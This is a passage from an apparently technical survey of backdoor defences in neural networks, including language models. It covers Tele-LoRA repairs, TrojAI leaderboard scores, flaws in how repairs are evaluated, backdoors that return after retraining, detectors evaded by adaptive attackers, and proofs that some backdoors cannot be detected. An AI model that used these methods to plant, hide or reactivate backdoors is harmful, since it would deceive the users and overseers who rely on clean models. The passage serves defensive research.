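Comparing activations is also harder when the models have different architectures, because a list of 4,096 activations can't be subtracted from a list of 2,048. The defender would have to learn how to convert one model's activations into the other's by running both on the same inputs. If those inputs don't include the trigger, the conversion may be accurate for ordinary activations but wrong for the direction she wants to remove.

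### Predicting a repair for a new model

Tele-LoRA, from TrojAI's SRI team, avoids copying a correction by learning how to make one. It is a small network that examines a suspect language model's activations and predicts a LoRA adapter to suppress the backdoor. The defender trains it on models whose triggers she knows, then applies it to models whose triggers she doesn't. Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *TeleLoRA*, describe the calculation for one layer as

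U, V = f(X), y = W(I + VᵀU)x + b

X contains the layer's activations for about 50 ordinary texts, and f is the network the defender trains. The layer originally computed Wx + b. The repair first adds VᵀUx to the input x, which changes x only in the few directions that U and V specify.

The network f processes every unit the same way, so if the suspect's units are in a different order, the columns of U and V change order to match. It also doesn't need a fixed number of units, so the same f can work on models of different sizes. Lin and colleagues train one version of f for each type of layer and use it at every depth. Reese and colleagues report a total of only 30,000 learnable parameters, although the adapters f produces can contain millions of numbers.

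To train f, Lin and colleagues pick a model, use f to predict its adapter, and check whether the adapted model gives the clean answer to a question that contains the trigger. They adjust f to reduce the error and repeat with another model. Once f is trained, repairing a suspect model takes only forward passes on ordinary text, which need much less memory than fine-tuning. Predicting the adapter in several small steps, and remeasuring the activations after each one, often worked better than predicting it all at once.

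Some of the evidence for transfer comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training and need no backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that Tele-LoRA, after training on one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also made a smaller Llama and a Gemma model more resistant to jailbreaks, though both differed from the training model in architecture and base model. When the new model was a further-trained version of the original Llama, Tele-LoRA did much better than copying the original's LoRA weights. So a correction that works for one model may not work for another, even when they share a base model and architecture.

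Lin and colleagues ran another jailbreak test to see whether lessons from different models could be combined. They gave each of eight models five jailbreaks for training, then tested every model on all 40. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the desired answers. Perplexity was 10.96 with Tele-LoRA, 11.31 with a separate adapter trained on each model's own five jailbreaks, and 11.86 when each adapter was trained on all the examples. Tele-LoRA's training had already included these models, so the test measured transfer to new jailbreaks, not to new models.

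The evidence on backdoors comes from a TrojAI test in which the organisers supplied two language models for training, one clean and one backdoored. Lin and colleagues added six ordinary public models and used jailbreak prompts in place of triggers. They submitted Tele-LoRA for testing on 21 hidden models with undisclosed architectures and triggers. Tele-LoRA had a Fidelity of 0.51, compared with 0.45 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples and 0.52 for the best competing entry.

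This is a harder test than most because the developers couldn't tune the method on the hidden models or their triggers. But nobody outside the test team could tell how many of the 21 models had a new base model or a new architecture, so the score can't be broken down by type of transfer. The score also doesn't show how well Tele-LoRA learns from a collection of known backdoored models, since its training set contained only one.

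Clean models also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after repair with Tele-LoRA (0.51) than after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning (0.56).

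## How a repair can pass its tests and still fail

Researchers testing a repair method have usually planted the backdoors themselves, so they know the triggers and can measure the ASR after every change to the method. This lets them fit the method to their test models and report results that a defender, who can't measure the ASR this way, is unlikely to get on a new network.

### Choosing settings by their results

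Every repair has settings, such as how many neurons to prune or how long to fine-tune. Suppose a repair works on 70% of backdoored models, whatever its settings. The chance that it works on all five models in a small test is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a researcher tries 20 settings on the same five models, and the settings succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works on all five is 1 − (1 − 0.17)²⁰, or about 97%. But if she reports the best setting, it still has only a 17% chance of working on all of the next five models.

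Real settings aren't independent, because similar settings tend to work on the same models. If the 20 settings behave like four independent ones, the chance of a perfect result is 52%. Using more test models also lowers this chance. With 20 models instead of five, it is less than 2%, even if all 20 settings are independent.

Song and colleagues explain unusually clearly how they chose their settings. For each repair, they made seven to nine candidate networks, for example by stopping after different numbers of epochs or pruning different fractions of the neurons. They discarded candidates with an ASR above 10% and kept the most accurate of the rest. This suited their purpose, since they were looking for damage in repairs that seem successful by the usual measures. But a defender without the trigger couldn't make the same selection.

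Even with the trigger, the selection often failed. The main experiment had 162 runs, three for each combination of six repairs, three attacks and three datasets. The counts in the paper's tables imply that in 28 runs, no candidate had an ASR of 10% or less. Song and colleagues left those runs out of their averages. For example, the ASR of 9.5% for attention distillation against a warping trigger on CIFAR-100 comes from a single run, because the other two failed.

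The results for Fine-Pruning suggest how much the selection can matter. Song and colleagues used the ASR to choose which of seven fractions of neurons to prune, whereas Iwahana and colleagues always pruned 20%. The table gives the ASR after repair for the three attacks both groups tested. The Input-Aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | Dataset | Fraction chosen using the ASR | Fraction fixed at 20% |
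|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 100% |
| BadNets | Traffic signs | 0.0% | 100% |
| Warping | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Warping | Traffic signs | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Input-Aware | CIFAR-10 | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| Input-Aware | Traffic signs | 0.4% | 75.6% |

The figures in the third column are all below 10% because Song and colleagues required it. When the fraction of neurons to prune was fixed, the same repair could remove a backdoor or leave it fully working. The groups also used different BadNets triggers and fine-tuned for different lengths of time, so the choice of fraction may not explain the whole difference. But pruning 20% was probably too little for BadNets, since in the original Fine-Pruning experiments the ASR dropped only after more than two thirds of a layer's neurons were removed.

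Using fixed settings for each dataset only partly solves the problem. Iwahana and colleagues set RNP's pruning threshold to 0.7 for CIFAR-10, 0.95 for traffic signs and 0.1 for TinyImageNet. Their ANP thresholds for the same datasets were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.001. These values cover most of the possible range, so a defender with a fourth dataset would have no obvious way to choose a threshold.

Song and colleagues cite a survey by Abad and colleagues, which found that researchers differ widely in how they choose settings, what they measure and what they assume the defender has. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, reduces some of these differences by providing common code and a standard test procedure. This makes comparisons fairer, but a developer can still overfit her repair to the benchmark's attacks, because she can run all of them while designing it.

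### More models from the same recipe

A larger test set makes a lucky result less likely, but it only provides evidence about models like those tested. Suppose a repair removes every backdoor with a patch trigger and none with a warping trigger. It would pass a test on 1,000 models with patch triggers, and the defender would still know nothing about how it handles warping triggers.

A repair that works on familiar triggers can still fail on a new one, as Fine-Pruning did on CIFAR-10. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, its average attack success rate (ASR) for five of the six attacks was 3.5%, and it lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points. A developer who had tested only those five would have had good reason to recommend it. On the sixth attack, BadNets, the ASR stayed at 100%, even though the trigger was similar to one of the other five. Both attacks pasted a sunflower onto the image.

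Changing the architecture can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues tested repairs against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-100 with three architectures. Ordinary fine-tuning and attention distillation never got the ASR down to 10% on a ResNet-18 or a variant of it, whichever candidate the researchers picked. On a VGG19, both methods succeeded and accuracy rose by more than 4 points. I-BAU succeeded on the two ResNets but failed on the VGG19. A developer who tested on only one of these architectures could therefore recommend a repair that fails on another.

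Test models can be secret and still be made the same way as the training models. In the TrojAI round that tested Tele-LoRA, the 21 hidden models were "drawn from an identical generating distribution", according to NIST's description of the round, *mitigation llm instruct oct2024*. The test was still demanding, because teams can't have seen much of that distribution's variety in two training models. But a good score would not have shown that a repair works on backdoors made by a different procedure.

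### Scores that combine ASR and accuracy

A repair has to lower the ASR without losing much accuracy, and researchers often combine the two in one score. TrojAI's score is

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair lowers the ASR from 0.98 to 0.10 and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90, Fidelity is (0.88 / 0.98) × (0.90 / 0.95), or 0.85. For language models, Reese and colleagues used the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, instead of accuracy.

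Iwahana and colleagues report a different score, the Defense Efficacy Rate (DER), which is also one of BackdoorBench's standard measures. The values in their tables follow

DER = (1 + fall in ASR − fall in accuracy) / 2

where a rise in either one counts as a fall of zero. The next table compares the two scores for a network that starts with an ASR of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.95.

| Outcome | ASR after | Accuracy after | Fidelity | DER |
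|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair changes nothing | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The repair mostly works | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| The repair ruins the network | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

DER is easy to misread because a repair that does nothing scores 50%, and one that ruins the network can score slightly more. Both repairs score low on fidelity, so fidelity summarizes a single repair better.

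An average of either score can still hide a complete failure. Suppose ten models all have an ASR of 1.00, and a repair lowers it to 0.10 on each without affecting accuracy. Another repair, also without affecting accuracy, lowers it to zero on nine models and leaves the tenth unchanged. The average ASR is 0.10 and the average Fidelity is 0.90 in both cases, but after the second repair, anyone using the tenth model would still have a fully working backdoor. Fine-Pruning's average DER on CIFAR-10, for example, was 90%, although it had no effect on the BadNets backdoor.

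A network with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered inputs. If a repaired traffic-sign classifier labels a stop sign with a yellow square as "warning" instead of "speed limit", the attack has failed, but the car still doesn't stop. BackdoorBench therefore also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their correct label.

### TrojAI's repair leaderboard

The table shows five entries from the leaderboard for TrojAI's language-model round, which Reese and colleagues reproduce. One is the example program the organisers gave to every team. ASR is the average after repair, and MMLU is the average for all 21 models.

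| Entry | Remaining ASR | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Tele-LoRA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Organisers' example | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest remaining ASR | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Lowest Fidelity | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The winning repair left most of the attacks working. The repair with the lowest attack success rate reduced the models' MMLU score to 0.25, the same as random guessing on four-option questions. Tele-LoRA left fewer successful attacks than the winner but came second because its models lost more general knowledge.

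The winner's score is even less impressive when compared with doing nothing. The average remaining ASR was 0.66, so Fidelity on the backdoored models alone could hardly have been above 0.34. The published average of 0.52 must therefore include clean models, for which Fidelity counts only the accuracy kept. The leaderboard's average MMLU scores for backdoored models, clean models and all models are consistent with 12 backdoored models and 9 clean ones. With that split, a program that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 0.43.

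We also estimate that the winner's Fidelity averaged about 0.18 on the 12 backdoored models. Its total across all 21 models was 21 × 0.52, or 10.9. If the 9 clean models kept about 97% of their MMLU scores, they contributed 9 × 0.97, or 8.7, which leaves only 2.2 for the backdoored models. The leaderboard doesn't show exactly how much the clean models lost, but any reasonable figure gives a similar answer.

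The leaderboard ranks teams by their best results, so repeated submissions could also have raised the scores somewhat. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

### Accuracy lost in a few classes

Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes, just as an average ASR can hide a surviving backdoor. Song and colleagues measure this damage by comparing each class's accuracy before and after repair. The loss for class c is

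D_c = max(0, accuracy on c before − accuracy on c after)

They report the largest drop in accuracy for any class and the average drop across the worst-affected fifth of the classes. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and one loses 30 points, another loses 10 and the other eight gain 5 each. The largest drop is 30 points and the average for the worst fifth is 20, but overall accuracy doesn't change.

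The table gives some of their results, averaged over the runs that passed the ASR test. Changes and losses are in percentage points.

| Repair and attack | Dataset | ASR after | Overall change | Loss in worst fifth | Loss in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3, Input-Aware | CIFAR-100 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| ANP, BadNets | CIFAR-100 | 5.7% | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| Fine-Pruning, Input-Aware | CIFAR-100 | 8.4% | +5.2 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
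| I-BAU, Input-Aware | Traffic signs | 0.9% | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuning, warping | CIFAR-10 | 9.8% | +0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

D3's repair was excellent by the usual measures, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of the three runs. If the traffic sign that lost 25 points after the I-BAU repair were the stop sign, the repair might cause more accidents than the backdoor.

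Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 30 of them, with gains and losses equally likely. The class's accuracy would then typically move by about 5 points, and the worst of 100 such classes would lose about 14. A loss of 10 points in one class is therefore weak evidence of real damage, but losses of 25 and 52 points are much too large to attribute to chance. Song and colleagues used only one backdoored model for each combination of dataset, attack and architecture, so their results don't show how much the losses vary between models.

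A defender who checks only the attacker's target class can miss the worst of the damage. The class that lost 52 points under ANP was the target, perhaps because ANP had pruned neurons that the backdoor shared with that class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations with usable results, the target was never the worst-affected class. For traffic signs with a warping trigger, the target lost nothing under any repair, while the worst-affected of the other classes lost 5 to 16 points.

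Different repairs also damaged different classes. For each pair of repairs, Song and colleagues listed the classes each repair affected worst, then divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, about the same as for two lists of 20 classes with seven in common (7/33, or 0.21). A defender therefore can't assume that the classes damaged by one repair are the ones to check after another.

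Giving every class equal weight in the overall figure doesn't make losses in individual classes much easier to see. Traffic-sign datasets have more images of some signs than others, so Song and colleagues recalculated the overall change with equal weights. The result differed from the original by less than half a point on average, because gains in other classes still offset large losses in a few.

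A defender can measure these losses without the trigger, unlike the ASR, but it is hard to get enough clean data. With 5% of CIFAR-100's training images, she has about 25 per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 4 points. She also can't fairly judge the repair on images she used to make it. If some classes matter much more than others, she should probably collect extra test images for those.

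### Backdoors that return

A repaired network can have an ASR near zero and still contain much of the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) by briefly retraining repaired image classifiers on 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean. The few with the trigger had the attacker's label and amounted to less than 1% of the triggered images in the original attack. After five epochs, the backdoor had returned in networks repaired by each of the five methods tested, including ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST. The average ASR recovered by about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

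Clean networks, by contrast, kept a low attack success rate after the same retraining. The triggered images were therefore too few to plant a new backdoor, and the repaired networks must have kept something that made the old one easy to relearn. The results were similar across three datasets and several architectures.

Min and colleagues also repaired networks by fine-tuning them on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. The backdoor didn't return in these networks, so a lasting repair is possible, at least for someone who has the trigger. This doesn't quite prove that the repair removed every trace of the backdoor, because teaching the networks to ignore the trigger might make the backdoor harder to relearn even if some of it remained.

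The small film-review model from the discussion of averaging shows how the ASR can miss a remaining backdoor. A very bad review scores −4, and the trigger adds 6 in the backdoored model, which makes the total positive. The attack fails if the trigger's weight is below 4, so a repair that lowers the weight to 3 and one that lowers it to 0 both have an ASR of zero on these reviews. But after the first repair, retraining only has to raise the weight by a little over 1 to restore the attack, compared with more than 4 after the second.

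Min and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They examined the networks on a straight line between the repaired weights and the original backdoored ones, and concluded that ordinary repairs don't move far enough from the backdoor along this line. Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move further. In outline, each update is

w ← w − η · gradient of L at (1 − ρ)·w + ρ·w₀

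where w is the current weights, w₀ the backdoored weights, η the learning rate and ρ a number between 0 and 1. The loss L is for images with a reconstructed trigger and their correct labels.

Suppose the trigger's weight in the film-review model is already down to 3. A very bad review with the trigger then scores −1, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.27. Halfway back to the backdoored model, the weight is 4.5, the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. The size of the update is proportional to this probability, so PAM's update, which is calculated at the halfway point, is more than twice as large as an ordinary repair's. PAM therefore keeps reducing the weight after an ordinary repair would have slowed.

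Min and colleagues report that PAM kept the ASR low after retraining in a range of settings, with good clean accuracy. It is the most promising answer to this problem so far, but it needs a reasonable reconstruction of the trigger, so a trigger that inversion can't recover might also defeat it.

An attacker doesn't always have to retrain the network to reactivate a backdoor. Min and colleagues trained a small generator to make faint changes to triggered images, so that a repaired network would respond to them as its retrained version did. They report that this reactivated the backdoor. The first version of the generator also fooled clean networks, which means it was partly producing ordinary adversarial examples. They then penalized the generator for changing the answers of a network repaired with the real trigger, which makes it more likely that the attack uses what is left of the backdoor.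 Song and colleagues cite a separate study by Zhu and colleagues, which also found that attackers can reactivate dormant backdoors in repaired networks.

Even an honest owner can bring a backdoor back by fine-tuning a repaired network on clean data, as happened with the traffic-sign classifier that Iwahana and colleagues pruned. That classifier had the largest rise in attack success rate (ASR) in an experiment that tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on traffic signs. Fine-tuning the pruned networks raised the ASR by more than 20 points in five of the 12 cases and lowered it by more than 10 points in four others. A defender who tests a repair and then fine-tunes the network therefore needs to test it again.

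### The source of the clean data

In most repair experiments, the defender has clean data from the same source as the attacker's training data. Someone who downloads a network usually doesn't have this data, and may have to use photographs from a different camera or country. The difference can change how well a repair works, as it did in research by Wei and colleagues that Song and colleagues cite.

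Results can vary even when the source stays the same. Song and colleagues did three runs, each starting from the same backdoored network but using a different random seed, which also selected a different 5% of the training images. In seven of the 48 combinations with usable results, the repair passed the ASR test in some runs and failed in others. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of other random choices during repair. A defender who repairs her network only once could get one of the failed runs, and she couldn't tell without the trigger.

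A repair that depends on the original training data may still be useful to a company that trained its own network on partly poisoned data. For a downloaded network, results obtained with data from a different source are much more relevant.

### Designing a better test

A developer should finalize a repair's settings before seeing the test models. If different datasets need different settings, she can specify a rule for calculating them from the network and its clean data, since a defender has both. For example, she could prune until accuracy on a separate set of clean images falls by 1 point. She should then run the repair once on each test model and count every failure, including runs where no candidate would have passed.

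The test models should include families of triggers that the developer hasn't used. She might choose her settings with patches and faint patterns, then test on warping triggers and triggers that differ for each image. Some test models should also come from another group, with a different architecture and training procedure. Changing one of these factors at a time shows which one causes a failure, while changing them together is closer to what a defender faces with a downloaded network.

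The number of models tested within each family still matters. If a repair works on all of 20 randomly chosen models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 models and no failures, the upper limit is about 5%. These limits apply only to models made in the same way as the test models, so 60 successes with patches don't show that the repair works with warping.

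The results should list the ASR and robust accuracy for every model, before and after repair, and the loss for every class. Clean models should get the same repair, with their results in a separate column so that they don't raise the backdoored models' average score. Including an unchanged copy of each model would show how much of the score is possible without any repair. The developer should also fine-tune the repaired models on clean data and measure the ASR again, then repeat Min and colleagues' brief retraining with triggered images, using clean models for comparison.

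A defender can run a smaller version of this test by planting several kinds of backdoor herself, tuning the repair on some of them, and checking the chosen settings on triggers she set aside. This takes much more work than using a paper's recommended settings, but it tests the repair on her own architecture and with the clean data she has.

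## What attackers who know the defence can do, and what has been proved

A defence that works on triggers its developer never used may still fail against an attacker who has studied it. Once a detector is public, an attacker can run it privately on a backdoored network and keep changing the network until the detector no longer flags it.

### Attacks on published detectors

Attackers can train backdoored networks to evade detectors that classify networks by their outputs. In *Game of Trojans* (2022), networks trained against such a detector evaded it every time on handwritten digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and satellite images (EuroSAT). The same detector caught ordinary backdoored networks on the digits and satellite images but missed them on CIFAR-10, possibly because its design was optimised against the evasive networks. A defender who updates her detector to catch the latest attack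 may therefore stop catching an older one. Sahabandu (2024), in a paper also called *Game of Trojans*, studied what happens when attacker and defender both keep retraining, and called the effectiveness of current detectors against such attackers an open problem.

Attackers can also evade detectors that examine weights, as Fields and colleagues showed for their own final-layer test. However, linear weight classification still detected the evasive networks of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge well once Huster and colleagues had sorted the weights. But their classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same evasive networks, which a defender facing a new attack wouldn't have.

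Two groups reported in 2026 that trigger inversion can fail too. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on image classifiers with a backdoor designed to be hard to detect in the weights. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the three methods had an average advantage of only 0.12. Advantage is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so 0.12 corresponds to being right 56% of the time. The trigger was a faint change to the whole image, which Neural Cleanse often misses anyway, so its failure is less surprising than that of the other two.

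*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) tested a different backdoor against two inversion methods, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, and three repairs: Fine-Pruning, limiting the size of the weights, and adding noise to them. None of the five neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in certain settings, an attacker can plant backdoors that evade every efficient test, including future ones, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions are true. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. No such test can distinguish the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones much better than guessing.

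One version of the result applies to any classifier but assumes the defender can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can efficiently produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and behaves normally otherwise.

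Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources its loan classifier. The supplier could sell applicants guaranteed approval through a small change to the last digits of the loan amount. The bank could test millions of applications without ever finding a valid signature. This version assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

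Even a defender who has the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates this backdoor, so trigger inversion fails. But she may be able to see that the network contains a signature check, since the proof doesn't guarantee that the check is hidden.

The other version hides the backdoor from a defender who has the architecture, all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But it covers only networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The hidden units can use cosine or ReLU activations. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

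For ReLUs, the proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA. In a clean network, the weights g into each hidden unit come from a standard normal distribution. In a backdoored one, they vary slightly more in one secret direction v:

clean: g ~ N(0, I), backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, v has length 1 and only a few non-zero entries, and θ is the extra variance. Adding a multiple of v to an input makes the hidden units respond more strongly, which changes the network's answer. A defender who knew v could check the variance in that direction and find 1 + θ instead of 1. Without v, she would have to search for it, and if the network has 1,000 inputs and v has 30 non-zero entries, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible sets of positions for those entries. There are better methods than trying them all, but researchers believe none is efficient when θ is small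 enough.

Unlike with the signature version, anybody who sees an input with and without the trigger can activate this backdoor on any other input, by subtracting one from the other and adding the difference. The user can also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers herself, if she can verify that the supplier used them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss. Fine-tuning then can't remove a backdoor. But a network that hasn't been tampered with would normally change during fine-tuning, so a defender who saw no change would have good reason to be suspicious.

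### Proofs for deeper networks

The 2022 proof for a defender with full access doesn't cover most networks in use, because they have many trained layers. Choudhary and colleagues extend it to pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers. Their attack adds a hidden signal to these layers and masks it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from a copy of the original with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

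Eggen and colleagues object that no ordinary training run would produce these noisy copies. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the copies must still count as clean because, under their assumptions, each copy classifies every input as the original does. This definition of a clean network is fair, but a defender screening downloads may reject some clean networks.

If a defender has the original weights and subtracts them from the suspect network's, she is left with either pure noise or noise that contains a secret direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, so the original weights don't help her identify the backdoor. They do show that somebody has added noise, and she can reject the network for that reason alone.

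A defender who knew the original network's accuracy could also use a drop in accuracy as evidence of a backdoor, at least in networks of the size tested. The backdoored networks were between 1.5 and 8.5 points less accurate than the originals, whereas the noisy copies should, in theory, be exactly as accurate as the originals. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks become ever wider.

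Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, rather than adding noise. The finished network differs from the clean one only in its output layer. They conjecture that detecting the change is impractical but don't prove it. They also assume that the defender has no clean model to compare with the suspect, which excludes defenders who have the base model or several models fine-tuned from it.

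In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks, where even a defender with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell whether a network has the backdoor. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest networks is then about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it were 0.1, and backdoored and honest networks were equally likely, the best possible test would be right 55% of the time.

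This backdoor lets the attacker change any input substantially while keeping the network's output almost the same, rather than sending inputs to a chosen class. A defender with unlimited computing power could find an original and changed input like this by trying every possibility. That wouldn't show that the network has a backdoor, because networks of this type without one also have such pairs. The attacker's advantage is that the backdoor makes them quick to find.

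Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction with cosine units. Someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no extra power.

| Construction | Networks covered | What the defender has | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | Proved, if one-way functions exist |
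| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights, data and random numbers | Proved, if certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights, data and random numbers | Proved, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | All weights | Proved against noisy copies, if sparse PCA is hard |
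| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | All weights, but no clean model | Conjectured |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other limits | All weights and unlimited computing | Proved, up to a small statistical difference |

### Backdoors made by poisoning data

None of these results shows that ordinary data poisoning produces an undetectable backdoor. The attackers in the proofs choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly, and someone who only adds mislabelled stop signs to a dataset can do neither. With poisoned data, training creates the backdoor in whatever way reduces the loss, which may leave obvious traces. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of it.

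The high AUCs on TrojAI's networks therefore do not contradict the theorems, but they are no evidence that the same detectors would find a cryptographic backdoor.

The TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington tried to explain why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. They compared two distributions of inputs and outputs. One describes the ordinary task. The other describes the task that the backdoored network has learned, in which inputs with the trigger are more common and lead to the target. The task distance d is the total variation distance between these distributions. When κβ is at least 1, the team proved that

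(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B), where Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β·Pr(B)

B is the set of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, and Pr(B) is its share of ordinary data. β measures how heavily the backdoor task weights the triggered versions of these inputs, and κ is how many times rarer those versions are in ordinary data. Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the trigger changes the outputs.

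Suppose β is 1 and κ is 1,000. If the trigger works on 90% of inputs, the distance is about 0.47. If it works only on one class, which makes up 10% of the data, the distance is about 0.09. The lower and upper limits differ by less than 0.001 in both cases. A backdoor is also further from the ordinary task if near copies of the trigger activate it, or if it causes mistakes on clean inputs. A careful attacker would therefore choose a trigger that near copies don't activate and that affects few inputs.

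The theorem limits the distance, but it doesn't prove that the distance determines whether a detector will succeed. A defender can't calculate the distance for a suspect network, because she doesn't know the trigger. The distance also doesn't account for computing time. A signature backdoor that works on every input could be far from the ordinary task even though no efficient series of queries would find it.

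### Recognising the trigger in an input

A defender may have a better chance if she can wait until the trigger appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
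3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger and both functions could swap the original and the backdoored function, and the defender could not tell which was which.

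With unlimited computing, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, rules that output 1 for numbers above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

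The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, and the defender's strategy relies on learning. She labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns to predict the labels, and checks whether her prediction for the input in question matches the function's output. She repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

Suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 100. The defender can use samples of 200,000 inputs, because each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where the backdoored function differs from the original. With that many correctly labelled examples, the best learning methods mispredict a new input at most 0.05% of the time. If ε were 1%, the defender could use only about 20 inputs per sample, which is too few to learn a function from this class.

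The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if a class has an efficient learning method, it also has an efficient defence. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker takes a circuit whose outputs look random, reverses its output on x* and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender then can't tell whether the output on x* has been reversed.

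A defender with unlimited computing power would still win. If the circuits take 100-bit inputs and each can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million and ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so their product is less than 10⁻²⁴. The defender then has enough information to find the backdoor, but no efficient way to use it.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf after k questions receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. If x* reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and b questions in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. If the trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, a + b must be at least 60. In a tree with 1,000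 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more questions, so a is almost certainly below 30 and b above 30, and the defender can detect the backdoor by counting the questions x* goes through.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They know of few examples, and none of their results provides one for neural networks. The favourable results don't apply directly to triggers such as a yellow square on a stop sign, because a real attacker chooses the trigger. The unfavourable result still applies, since letting the attacker choose the trigger can only make defence harder.

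### Removing a backdoor without finding it

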